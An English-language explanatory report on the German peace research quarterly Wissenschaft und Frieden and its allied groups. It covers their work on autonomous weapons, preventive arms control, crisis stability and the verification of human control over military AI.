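# Wissenschaft und Frieden: German peace research on autonomous weapons and military AI

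## What is Wissenschaft und Frieden, and who stands behind it?

*Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace", W&F) is a German quarterly for peace research, the academic study of why wars happen and how societies can avoid them. It first appeared in November 1983. Political scientists, physicists, computer scientists, psychologists and peace activists write in it about conflicts, armament and disarmament. Their subjects have come to include armed drones, cyberwar and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The journal belongs to a small German milieu alongside FIfF (an association of computer professionals), a few university groups that apply physics and computer science to arms control, and peace groups that campaign against what they call killer robots. Quite a few people belong to two or three of these.

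### From information service to quarterly

A missile deployment prompted the journal's founding. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. The talks failed. In autumn 1983 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles, but the West German parliament confirmed the deployment on 22 November, and the first Pershing II missiles arrived within days.

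The first issue of the *Informationsdienst Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Information Service Science and Peace") came out a few days after the deployment began, under the headline "Auch nach den Pershings", roughly "After the Pershings, too". The protest had just lost its immediate object, but the headline implied that scientists would keep intervening in questions of war and peace. In the mid-1980s, a contributor to Wissenschaft und Frieden described it as a forecast meant partly as self-encouragement, and judged that it had held up. By then scientists were debating the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's programme for missile defence in space. The same issue carried an interview on when the programme would breach the 1972 treaty against missile defences, and another contributor put its budget on a par with the Federal Republic's entire annual research spending. The journal was therefore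 covering military technology, and the question of who does the research for it, from early on.

The journal later dropped "information service" from its title. It may have been a quarterly from the start. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a Bremen computer scientist who has represented FIfF on the journal's committees, wrote in 2020 that it had come out four times a year since 1983. The Peace Academy Rhineland-Palatinate's *New issue of the journal "Wissenschaft und Frieden"* (2025) announced the November 2025 issue, which belongs to the journal's 43rd year and costs 15 euros.

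### Publishers, money and readers

A registered association, the Informationsstelle Wissenschaft und Frieden (IWIF), is legally responsible for the journal, which no university or commercial press owns. The association has held charitable status since 1978, five years before the first issue. The journal also has a group of publishing organisations, which numbered eleven when Kreowski described it in 2020. They include the Arbeitsgemeinschaft für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung (AFK), which is the professional association of German peace researchers, and the Zentrum für Konfliktforschung, a research centre. The Bund demokratischer Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftler, another member, organises academics on the political left, and the Informationsstelle Militarisierung is an openly antimilitarist group that tracks German and European defence policy. *On our own behalf* reports that the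 Peace Academy Rhineland-Palatinate joined later, when the journal was almost forty years old.

These organisations also take part in the journal's work. The AFK has one delegate on the editorial team and another on the board, according to AFK's *W&F*. David Scheuing, as responsible editor, runs the journal under the board with an editorial team that has long relied on volunteers.

Wissenschaft und Frieden is a small journal. Its *Mediadaten 2026* (2025), a sheet for advertisers, lists a circulation of 1,000, made up of 750 print subscribers and other regular recipients and 250 digital subscriptions. A full-page advertisement costs 650 euros. In March 2020 Paul Schäfer of the editorial team and Johannes M. Becker of the board told readers that subscriptions had long failed to cover the cost of printing, and Kreowski warned that the reserves were running out. A subscription then cost 35 euros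 a year, so even a thousand people paying full price would have brought in 35,000 euros, hardly enough to pay one full-time editor. Schäfer and Becker wanted to keep the printed issue, rebuild the website and pay the editorial office better, funded by higher subscription prices, donations and supporting memberships at 60 euros or more. The journal survived, though the price of a single issue has since risen by two thirds.

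The journal had won the Göttingen Peace Prize two years before that appeal. The foundation of the science journalist Roland Röhl awards the prize for peace research of practical use and for outstanding practical work towards peace. The journal meets both criteria because it carries research to activists and politicians. It published the speeches from the ceremony in its second issue of 2018. IANUS, a group of scientists at the technical university in Darmstadt who worked on some of the same questions, won the prize in 2000.

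### Editing, peer review and dossiers

The journal's articles are not peer-reviewed in the usual academic sense, in which outside specialists judge a manuscript before an editor accepts it. In their guidelines for authors, the editors ask for texts that a broad public can follow, with few references, none for generally known facts, and all foreign quotations in German (Wissenschaft und Frieden, 2022). They cut and alter the text themselves, then send it back for the author's approval. They welcome unsolicited manuscripts. Articles become free to read online a year after print publication, so the readership is probably much larger than the circulation.

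Many authors know their field first-hand and have published the underlying research in peer-reviewed form elsewhere. But their articles in the journal are informed arguments that an editor has checked for sense and style, and readers who want the measurements or the full evidence have to consult the longer work.

A useful comparison is *Sicherheit und Frieden* ("Security and Peace"), which also began in 1983. Dieter S. Lutz, then deputy director of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), founded it. According to Schneider's *38 years of contemporary history in the mirror of the magazine S+F*, Lutz wanted to bring peace researchers and the security establishment, including soldiers, into one conversation. One of its last editors was a naval officer. According to the publisher's description in Nomos' *S&F Sicherheit und Frieden*, authors could choose between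 review by the editorial team and double-blind peer review, where author and referee do not learn each other's names. The journal closed with its 2020 volume.

The peer-reviewed counterpart today is therefore the *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (ZeFKo), which appears twice a year and, according to IFSH's *Academic Journal for Studies in Peace and Conflict (ZeFKo)*, sends everything through strict double-blind review. The AFK helps to publish both ZeFKo and *Wissenschaft und Frieden*, and AFK presents them as serving different readers, from academic experts to a public with an interest in peace policy. (All three journals have advertised themselves as the leading one of their kind. The kinds differ enough that this is just about possible.)

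Several times a year, subscribers also receive a dossier, a numbered supplement on a single theme. Partner organisations often produce these dossiers, which lets groups with expertise but no journal of their own reach the readership. For a dossier on feminist peace research, the Arbeitskreis Feministische Friedensforschung's call for papers, *Einladung zum Beitragen* (2024), asked for abstracts of up to 250 words by 23 June and drafts of at most 15,000 characters by 18 August. Editors and fellow contributors then commented on the drafts, with final versions due on 1 October and publication before the end of the year. The guest editors are responsible for the content. This "peer feedback", with six weeks for comments and revisions, can improve a text considerably, but it does not give referees the power to reject it.

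The dossquiers' partners vary widely. In 2018 a research unit on right-wing extremism in Düsseldorf produced a dossier on the AfD and the Pegida movement, according to the notice in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft & Frieden 4/2018 „Kriegsführung 4.0“* (2018). In 2019 the Aachen physicist Malte Göttsche wrote the editorial for dossier 88, which covered how inspectors could verify nuclear disarmament. FIfF has been the usual partner for dossiers on computers and weapons.

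### FIfF, the computer professionals

FIfF stands for Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung, the forum of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. Its founders came together in 1984, in the wake of the same missile dispute, because they feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. Both superpowers relied on computers to process radar and satellite signals and warn of a nuclear attack, and these systems had already failed. In November 1979, a training scenario running on the computers of the North American air defence command looked to its operators like a real Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip set off further false alarms. Officers had time to check and found the errors. But a Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. With so little time to check, a government might come to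 trust the computers and launch its own missiles on a false warning. The software also had to work in a nuclear attack, and no one could test it under those conditions.

Joseph Weizenbaum was a well-known figure who shared this worry. Born in Berlin and driven out as a child by the Nazis, he wrote ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. He was so disturbed by how readily people confided in it that he became one of the sharpest critics of his own field. He supported FIfF from its early years, and the association now awards a student prize in his name. The worry persists. In November 2023, the journal hosted an online talk by Karl Hans Bläsius on artificial intelligence in early-warning systems and the risk of nuclear war, according to Wissenschaft und Frieden's *Guest Op-Ed of Female Nobel Laureates* (2025) and the event notices beside it.

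FIfF co-publishes the journal, works with it on dossiers and holds seats in its bodies. Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht represented FIfF on the board for many years while Kreowski sat on the advisory council, and the two swapped places around 2018. Another member, Thomas Gruber, worked in the editorial team for two years until the end of 2019, but FIfF could not find a successor. Kreowski argues that FIfF should keep up the effort because the social sciences dominate the journal and somebody has to contribute the engineering. In 2018, IWIF and FIfF together published a dossier on cyber armament and civilian IT security, which went out with both the journal and FIfF's own quarterly, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, according to the latter's *Wissenschaft & Frieden 2/2018 „Wissenschaft im Dienste des Militärs“* (2018).

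### Physicists and computer scientists at the universities

Most German peace researchers are social scientists. A much smaller number study the weapons themselves, asking what a new technology can do, what would follow if armies bought it, and how inspectors could check whether a state had kept a promise to do without it. In *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020) trace this work to physicists who became alarmed by nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. They credit Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who set up a research unit in Hamburg, as the field's founding father in Germany. Small groups followed in Bochum, Darmstadt, Hamburg and Kiel in the 1980s, and a national research association, FONAS, was founded in 1996.

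The three most important sites for research on autonomous weapons and military computing are Dortmund, Darmstadt and Hamburg. The physicist Jürgen Altmann works on physics and disarmament at the technical university in Dortmund, and he has shaped much of the German thinking on preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies deploy it. In Darmstadt, Christian Reuter leads PEASEC, a group in the computer science department that studies cyberattacks, the military use of civilian software, and IT as a means of keeping peace. Hamburg has the Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for Science and Peace Research, which has had the first endowed chair in the field since 2006. According to Kalinowski and Spitzer, the centre absorbed an existing unit on biological weapons and began working with the political scientists of IFSH. Aachen, a fourth site, concentrates on nuclear verification.

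The network is thin, and in 2020 only Darmstadt and Hamburg had full professorships. The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises German governments on science policy, warned in 2019 that the field had once led internationally but was now in a precarious position. Reuter and colleagues agree, though they have an interest in this view because they are asking for posts in their own discipline. Their structural explanation is still convincing. A physicist who works on treaties doesn't fit neatly into a physics or political science department, so when a professor retires, no faculty feels obliged to hire a similar replacement.

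A verification researcher at a university may spend years on one technical problem, such as detecting the krypton-85 gas that escapes when a plant secretly extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The journal explains in a few pages why the problem matters, and activist groups turn the conclusion into a demand to a minister. Some people, however, are involved in more than one of these activities. In January 2018 the journal and a Bonn research institute organised an evening on cyberwar, which Altmann and Meyer-Ebrecht reported on in FIfF's magazine. Their *Angriff und Verteidigung in der Ära des Cyberkriegs* places the event within the journal's annual meeting. In January 2025 Scheuing, Kreowski, the chair of FIfF and several Hamburg researchers signed an open letter on medium-range missiles, the issue with which the journal had started. This overlap brings research to campaigners quickly, but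 it also makes agreement between the journal, FIfF and a professor weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected sources.

### Autonomous weapons, human control and the CCW

Reuter and colleagues distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely controlled drones by whether the control computer selects and attacks the target without human intervention. A drone that only flies or navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon. Israel Aerospace Industries has built both kinds. Its Heron TP, a large drone that the German armed forces lease, can follow a route by itself, but a crew on the ground watches the video, chooses what to attack and releases the missile. Its Harpy is a small explosive aircraft for destroying air defences. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles and scans for radar signals. When it detects a radar of the right type, it dives onto the transmitter without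 anyone confirming the target.

Some governments would call the Harpy merely automated, because it reacts to one kind of signal and does nothing that resembles judgement. The debate then turns to human control, the requirement that people keep enough knowledge, time and power to decide on an attack. A commander who sends out a Harpy has chosen the area, the moment and the type of target, but does not know which radar it will hit or whether an ambulance will be parked beside it. States and researchers disagree about whether that is enough control. The same difficulty arises with weapons that a person fires. If software proposes a target to a drone crew and gives them ten seconds to approve it, the crew formally decides, but with little time and perhaps no knowledge beyond what is on the screen. Military software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the last step to a person is called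 a decision-support system.

The main diplomatic forum on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty of 1980. It has a general framework and separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol. The member states have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, first in informal meetings and since 2017 in a formal group of government experts. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

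## What is preventive arms control, and how would it apply to autonomous weapons?

Preventive arms control tries to limit a weapon while it is still in research, development or testing. Governments have usually limited weapons only after their armies had bought them in large numbers. Researchers assess what would happen if armies introduced the weapon, and if they expect serious harm, they propose a limit that states could agree on and verify. For autonomous weapons, the usual proposal is a rule that a person must decide on each attack.

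### Why arms control came too late

The main examples come from the nuclear arms race. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union soon followed, but the two governments did not agree on their first limits for the long-range missiles that could deliver it until 1972. By then engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, which made a first strike more attractive. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys in a silo. With three warheads per missile, it can destroy up to three. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to shoot first.

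In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, Altmann (2026) recalls that the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe warned in 1968 that missile defences would not stop a nuclear attack and would only lead both sides to build more missiles. Another physicist, Herbert York, explained soon afterwards that multiple warheads and missile defences were linked, because each gave the other side a reason to want more. The governments acted on only part of this advice. The 1972 agreements limited missile defences strictly and missiles moderately, but did not limit multiple warheads.

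Civilian technology is easier to regulate than weapons. A state can inspect a factory, withdraw its licence and prosecute the owner, but no authority has such power over states. When states arm themselves for defence, their neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and everyone ends up less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Limits on weapons therefore have to be voluntary and mutual, and each party must be able to verify that the others comply.

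### The method and its criteria

Five German research groups developed a common framework around 2000 and published their first results in a dossier of Wissenschaft und Frieden in 2001. As Altmann describes it, the work has four steps:

1. Scientists and engineers work out what the technology will be able to do, how a weapon's effect spreads and what it does to a target.
2. They ask how armies would probably use it, against which targets, in what unusual ways and with what damage to bystanders.
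3. They assess the consequences against a fixed list of criteria.
4. If the result is bad on even one criterion, they look for possible limits, for ways to verify them, and for how far the limits would have to reach into civilian uses.

The table lists the criteria, together with the dangers that Altmann has named for uncrewed and autonomous weapons over the years.

| Criterion | Danger |
|---|---|
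| Existing arms-control treaties | New armed vehicles may fall outside treaty definitions of tanks or combat aircraft |
| The laws of war | Software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether harm to civilians is proportionate |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Uncrewed vehicles could carry nuclear weapons |
| Military stability | Pressure to strike first, and accidental war |
| Arms race | Faster decisions bring such an advantage in combat that rivals must follow |
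| Proliferation | About 30 countries already had armed drones in 2019 |
| People, environment, society | Small and cheap systems would suit terrorists |

Few new weapons would get through the assessment without a single bad result, so most of the method's value lies in the fourth step, where a researcher has to propose a limit that is narrow enough to be acceptable and clear enough to check. Altmann's early study of microsystems, devices smaller than a millimetre, illustrates this. He had no objection to some military uses, such as sensors that detect chemical weapons, but he wanted to ban very small robots. He proposed a general prohibition on artificial mobile systems below a certain size, for example 20 or 50 centimetres. This would not have affected existing cruise missiles and drones, and inspectors could have checked compliance by measuring the devices.

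Altmann lists a dozen or so treaties with preventive elements, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996. The list is a bit generous, since armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale decades before the convention of 1993, and that treaty's preventive element is that it also forbids developing new ones. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a clearer case, and the closest to autonomous weapons, because states added it to the CCW before any army had introduced such lasers widely. Altmann concedes that preventive measures never significantly slowed the overall race for better weapons.

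The Bundestag's own office for technology assessment has published 188 work reports, and Altmann can name only five studies from it on military topics.

### Why Altmann puts stability first

Diplomats in Geneva have mostly discussed whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. The answer depends on how good the technology is, and it keeps improving. In the 2010 interview *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann expected that computers would not match a capable commander's judgement for another one or two decades. He added that if robots ever did consistently better than people, one could argue that the laws of war required armies to use them. Sixteen years have since passed, and anyone who argues for a ban because the software isn't good enough has to keep checking whether that is still true.

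The stability argument would still apply if the machines became excellent. Altmann centred his written statement to a Bundestag subcommittee, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), on it. He pointed out that the United States and Britain had no military need for autonomous attack in the wars they were then fighting, because nobody threatened their drones or radio links. Armies want autonomous weapons for a war against an opponent of roughly equal strength. He repeated the stability argument to the same subcommittee in *Thesen zur Anhörung „Die Zukunft der globalen Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollarchitektur“* (2023), where he asked for stability to be the main criterion in all arms control.

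### How machines could start a war

Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer published the escalation argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. It concerns crisis stability, which exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose that two fleets of autonomous aircraft or boats patrol close to each other during a severe crisis. A missile would arrive within seconds, so a fleet that waits for orders may lose its machines before it can use them. Both militaries therefore program their machines to return fire at once. If a sensor then mistakes a reflection of the sun for a missile's exhaust flame, or the software has a bug, one machine fires in response to an attack that never happened. The other side's machines return fire, and the two countries are at war without either government having decided to fight.

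As an example of the time pressure, a supersonic missile takes about 7 seconds to cover 5 kilometres, according to Altmann. That is roughly 714 metres per second. The other figures here are illustrative.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| **Warning time: missile covers 5 km** | **7 seconds** |
| Sensor detects the launch and raises the alarm (illustrative) | 1 second |
| Data reach a distant operator and the order comes back (illustrative) | 1 second |
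| Operator checks the alarm and decides (illustrative) | 10 seconds |
| The fleet's own missile leaves its launcher (illustrative) | 1 second |
| **Time needed with a human decision** | **13 seconds** |
| **Time needed without operator and radio link** | **2 seconds** |

With an operator, the response comes 6 seconds too late. Without one, the fleet has 5 seconds to spare, and this difference is the military case for autonomy. The operator could meet the deadline by deciding in 4 seconds, but that is hardly enough time to tell whether the flash was a missile or the sun. Keeping the fleets farther apart would help more. A missile at the same speed covers about 9.3 kilometres in 13 seconds, so a separation of 10 kilometres would give the operator just enough time. If the operator's government wanted two minutes to telephone the other side, the fleets would have to stay about 88 kilometres apart.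 Altmann told the Bundestag in 2023 that a ballistic missile needs 7 minutes to fly 500 kilometres, which peace researchers have long considered dangerously short.

A false alarm may be likely across a fleet even if it is very rare for each machine. If 200 machines patrol for ten days, and each produces one false alarm per 100,000 hours of operation (again an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one false alarm is about 38 per cent.

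Nobody can test how the two fleets would behave together, either, because no military will lend its control software to the enemy for a trial. Altmann compares this with automated share trading, where interactions between programs have caused sudden crashes within minutes. Stock exchanges responded by introducing an emergency stop, but no one could impose one on the fleets of two states.

Nobody has observed such a war, so the evidence for all this consists of analogies. The best are the false alarms of the Cold War, about a dozen of which are known. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had minutes to assess the report, which he correctly judged to be false.

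One weak spot in this argument is that a government could order uncrewed machines to absorb the first shot and wait, since no crew would be at risk. Altmann acknowledges this option, but notes that it means sacrificing the machines if the attack is real. A commander might accept that for a few cheap quadcopters. It seems much less likely for a fleet that protects nuclear submarines, where a mistake would also be worst.

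The argument has persuaded people outside Altmann's immediate circle. *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019) is a study for the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises parliament and government. It cites the argument and concludes that a rule requiring human control over targeting would also limit the speed of combat, and so dampen escalation even if the treaty never mentions stability.

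### Checking a promise about software

Compliance with such a rule is hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, a difference that measuring the aircraft won't reveal. *Künstliche Intelligenz in Waffensystemen als Herausforderung für die Rüstungskontrolle* (Lück 2019) reviews the features that inspectors have traditionally relied on. The article is a shortened version of his master's thesis, which won FIfF's student prize.

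Inspectors can count tanks because they recognise them, but software has no outward appearance. States can also ban a weapon because of how it works, as they did with anti-personnel mines, which go off under soldiers and children alike. To check how software works, however, inspectors would probably get only machine code, which is very hard to turn back into something readable. Even readable code would not explain the decisions of a neural network, a program whose rules come from training on examples. SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a trained model as a black box and adds that methods for making it explainable lower its performance.

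States can also ban a visible capability, as the test-ban treaty does with nuclear explosions, but a software update can remove a capability before an inspection and restore it afterwards. They can limit the vehicle that carries a weapon, as they have done with missiles, but the same targeting program may run on a drone, a boat or a gun turret. Dahlmann and Dickow found the same problem with a proposal to exempt all systems that exist on a certain date, because an update could later make an exempt weapon autonomous.

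Altmann proposes avoiding this problem by checking whether a person made the decision, rather than inspecting the software. In 2013, he and Mark Gubrud, another physicist, proposed that each remotely controlled weapon should securely record the data from its operation. Lück describes a version called the "Glass Box", in which the weapon logs all its actions and decisions. The state that owns the weapon keeps the log, so it does not have to reveal military secrets. An international organisation receives only a hash, a short checksum calculated from the log. If anyone later changes a single character in the log, the checksum no longer matches. When other states suspect an illegal attack, the organisation can ask for the log and check it against the hash.

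This is clever, because the inspector does not need to understand the neural network. But a matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the log since the organisation received the checksum. It doesn't prove that the log was true to begin with, that an operator who pressed "approve" had understood the situation, or that the state had no other weapons without a box. The log also comes out after the attack, when it may help to establish guilt but can no longer stop an escalation. It could therefore contribute to stability only by deterring governments from cheating, since they might be found out.

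Computer scientists would need years of engineering to make the concept work. Thomas Reinhold of the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF has written about the duties of his profession in one of the journal's dossiers. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, Halbleiter und die neue Geopolitik der Sicherheit*, he also calls on technology assessors to take up new military technologies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits for AI in nuclear weapons, because compliance would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

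### Definitions, dual use and rivals

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and some of the proposed ones would make a ban meaningless. The German defence ministry's 2014 definition covered only weapons primarily meant to kill people, and only if they could learn. A German paper for the Geneva talks in 2018 added self-awareness. Altmann objected in 2019 that armies could soon deploy many weapons that choose and attack targets without these abilities, and that a treaty on self-aware machines would not cover them. He prefers the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which depends only on whether a person or the machine selects and attacks the target. Under that definition, ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would need an explicit exemption. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition as the Red Cross, which suggests that the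 wording is a smaller problem than governments' disagreement over which of their own weapons they are prepared to give up.

Dahlmann and Dickow think that human control is the better starting point, but that it first has to be defined. By 2019 nearly everyone in Geneva endorsed the principle, which was easy for governments because it committed them to very little. In the SWP study, control is meaningful if operators know enough about the situation, can realistically foresee what the machine will do and the consequences, and can still change it. The American military selects moving targets in six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A treaty could require a person at "target", where officers weigh the harm to civilians, and at "engage", where someone fires. But if software has already filtered the sensor data at "find", that person chooses from a list without knowing what is missing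 from it. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore wanted the German defence ministry to set out in a strategy document what it understands by human control, and suggested that rules might also have to consider a weapon's range, speed and time in the air.

Altmann's demand has become more flexible. In 2010 he called for a human decision on each use of a weapon. By 2023 he was asking for a graded ban, or a requirement for meaningful human control over all uncrewed weapons. The older demand is easier to check, but the newer one probably has a better chance of acceptance.

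Dual use, the fact that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, is a more serious obstacle. Dahlmann and Dickow write that it makes export controls and verification practically impossible, because anyone can buy the sensors and software on the civilian market and adapt them with little effort. The Friedensgutachten, the annual joint report of the German peace research institutes, similarly argues in *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026) that authorities would have to control abstract functions instead of products, which it describes as barely practicable.

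One reply is to restrict what armies do and leave the components alone. The treaty on biological weapons does this by banning germs and equipment only when they have no justified peaceful purpose, so medical laboratories can continue their work. Dahlmann and Dickow also consider a limit on use more practical than a ban on development, which might hamper civilian robotics. But limiting only use gives up much of the prevention, because an army that is allowed to develop and test autonomous weapons can break the ban on using them as soon as a war starts.

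Another problem is that rivals might not join. Dahlmann and Dickow concede that once one side has machines that react faster than people, its opponents have strong tactical reasons to copy them. Altmann does not ask any state to disarm alone. In 2010 he wanted export rules inside a treaty that binds all relevant states, and trusted that governments would come to see this as in their own interest. He criticised one-sided export controls because they leave out some producers and do not limit the weapons of the countries that impose them.

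AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, suggests that willing states could instead leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as they did in Oslo with cluster munitions. The treaty would not immediately bind the big military powers, but its standards could spread, and ignoring them could damage a state's reputation. This is a reasonable hope for protecting civilians. The treaty would do much less for crisis stability, because the fleets that might escalate unintentionally into war would belong to the powers that had stayed outside it.

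### The outlook in 2026, and AI as an inspector's tool

The Friedensgutachten calls a legally binding ban unrealistic in 2026, and Altmann describes the world situation as extremely unfavourable for preventive arms control. He still wants the research done soon so that proposals are ready if politics improves, and because they might help improve it. That is a fair argument for a small research budget, but the success of preventive arms control now depends on political change that researchers can do little to bring about.

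Meanwhile the military pressure has grown, and as Altmann expected, it has come from a fight between comparable opponents, in this case the war in Ukraine. Electronic jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Some units steer their drones through long glass-fibre cables, which limits range and agility, and manufacturers offer drones that can finish an attack without a link. The German company Helsing advertises its HX-2 with this ability. According to the Friedensgutachten, people still make most decisions to attack, although the technology to automate them has existed for years. The Friedensgutachten attributes this restraint to the international debate. That may be right, but commanders may also distrust a weapon that could attack their own troops, and this reason for restraint would disappear as the software improves.

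The *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a yearbook on technology and arms control, deliberately covers only systems that exist or soon will. PRIF and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen produce it with funding from the German Foreign Office. In its press release, PRIF (2025) warns that AI could destabilise security by speeding up combat, but adds that it could also help inspectors evaluate large amounts of data. PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025) lists verification as one of the yearbook's three main themes, alongside military planning and the risks in biology and chemistry. The Friedensgutachten agrees, as might be expected given that seven of the eleven people who wrote its chapter also wrote for the Monitor.

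There is still a strong case for such tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, and satellites can photograph almost any place on Earth every few hours. Inspectors cannot look at all these pictures, but software could pick out the few that show a truck where none should be. Monitors have already tried similar systems in ceasefires and peace missions. A government accused of cheating will want to know how the software reached its conclusion, and methods that can explain this exist for only a few applications. The Friedensgutachten therefore recommends that Germany hold a workshop to win other states over.

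The FIfF jury that awarded Lück his prize was more sceptical than he was. In its view, learning software gives unpredictable results that nobody can reproduce, so it cannot be trusted for verification. This goes too far because, as SIPRI notes, developers usually leave a model unchanged once it is in use, and an unchanged model can be run again on the same picture in front of both parties. The model may still be wrong about the truck, but an inspector can then check on site.

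## What has the journal published on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Wissenschaft und Frieden came to military AI through cyberwar, publishing a dossier on warfare in cyberspace in 2015, an issue on automated warfare in 2018, two dossiers on drones and autonomous weapons in 2020, and one on military AI in 2021. Its contributors are broadly critical of these technologies but disagree about what is most worrying. Some focus on weapons that choose their own targets, others on the institutes and investors behind military software. Two AI researchers in the same circle think the computers that warn of a nuclear attack are more dangerous than either.

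### From cyberwar to "Warfare 4.0"

The journal produced the 2015 dossier with FIfF, two years before the Bundeswehr set up a separate command for cyberspace. The new command was the subject of the journal's public evening in Bonn in January 2018. Altmann and Meyer-Ebrecht report that the event's title referred to "ambivalences between attack and defence". An army needs an unrepaired software flaw to break into an enemy's network. If it keeps the flaw secret for later use, hospitals and power stations at home remain vulnerable too.

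Issue 4/2018 was titled "Kriegführung 4.0", a play on "Industrie 4.0", the German government's slogan for networked factories. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft & Frieden 4/2018 „Kriegsführung 4.0“* (2018), the editors saw signs of a fundamental upheaval in military affairs, both in cyberspace and in the growing automation of weapons and decisions.

For this issue Frank Sauer, the political scientist who had written with Altmann on escalation, and Thomas Gruber of the editorial team held an exchange about "concrete and diffuse risks". Their other work from that year suggests that they started far apart. Sauer's *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften* (2018), a paper for the government's Federal Academy for Security Policy, listed military tasks that AI could do well, including logistics, maintenance and the early detection of crises. He considered autonomy in weapons much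 more sensitive and wanted the government to act on it. Gruber's *Verquickung der mathematischen und informatischen Forschung an zivilen deutschen Hochschulen* (2018), a doctoral thesis with Kreowski as first examiner, examined how mathematics and computer science at civilian universities contribute to modern warfare, a starting point from which software for military logistics is also part of the problem.

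Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who founded an international committee for robot arms control with Altmann and others in 2009, wrote about human control. In his academic work he distinguishes five levels:

1. A person considers the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses from it.
3. Software chooses a target, and a person has to approve it.
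4. Software chooses a target and attacks unless a person objects within a limited time.
5. Software chooses and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Most campaigns against killer robots focus on the fifth level. Sharkey was uneasy about even the third, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry.

Marius Pletsch, a peace activist, used the example of armed drones to show how automation advances. Modern drones could already fly, navigate and do part of the reconnaissance by themselves, while crews still released the weapons. Because an air force can automate such tasks one at a time, there may be no single step at which people clearly give up control.

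The issue also includes a technical proposal by Moritz Kütt and Alex Glaser, who want inspectors to use computers from the 1970s when they check nuclear warheads. The host country fears that a modern computer might leak its secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it. Their chosen processor has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for both sides to examine, and its makers had no reason to plant a back door for use in warhead inspections decades later.

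### Two dossiers in 2020

Dossier 89, "Mit Kampfdrohnen und Killerrobotern – für gerechten Frieden?" ("With combat drones and killer robots, for a just peace?"), came with the second issue of 2020, while German politicians were debating whether to arm the Bundeswehr's drones. In their ethics of "just peace", the German churches start from the conditions of peace, such as law and social justice, and ask whether force can serve them. Supporters of armed drones argued that they protect soldiers and let a crew watch a target for hours before firing. Even if that is true, the drones may not bring a conflict any closer to an end.

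The notice in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) criticizes security politicians for expecting the public to believe that autonomous weapons promote peace and justice. Martin Pilgram contributed a survey of the development of war drones, which Frey (2021) cited in a journal on social movements.

Dossier 90, "Autonomous weapon systems – on the advance?", followed one issue later. According to FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), it covers definitions, ethics, international law and verification for lay readers.

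Earlier that year, an article in FIfF's magazine, FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), argued that the words "killer robot" make people think of the Terminator, but that the reality is less spectacular and perhaps more dangerous. Its example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The software was meant to find objects in the footage and help officers decide quickly what to do. Maven doesn't fire anything, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect it.

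### Dossier 93, "Artificial intelligence goes to war"

Kreowski and Aaron Lye, another Bremen computer scientist, devised and edited Dossier 93 in 2021. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (2021), they also edited a set of articles with the same title for FIfF's magazine, which came with the dossier enclosed and had a print run of 1,200.

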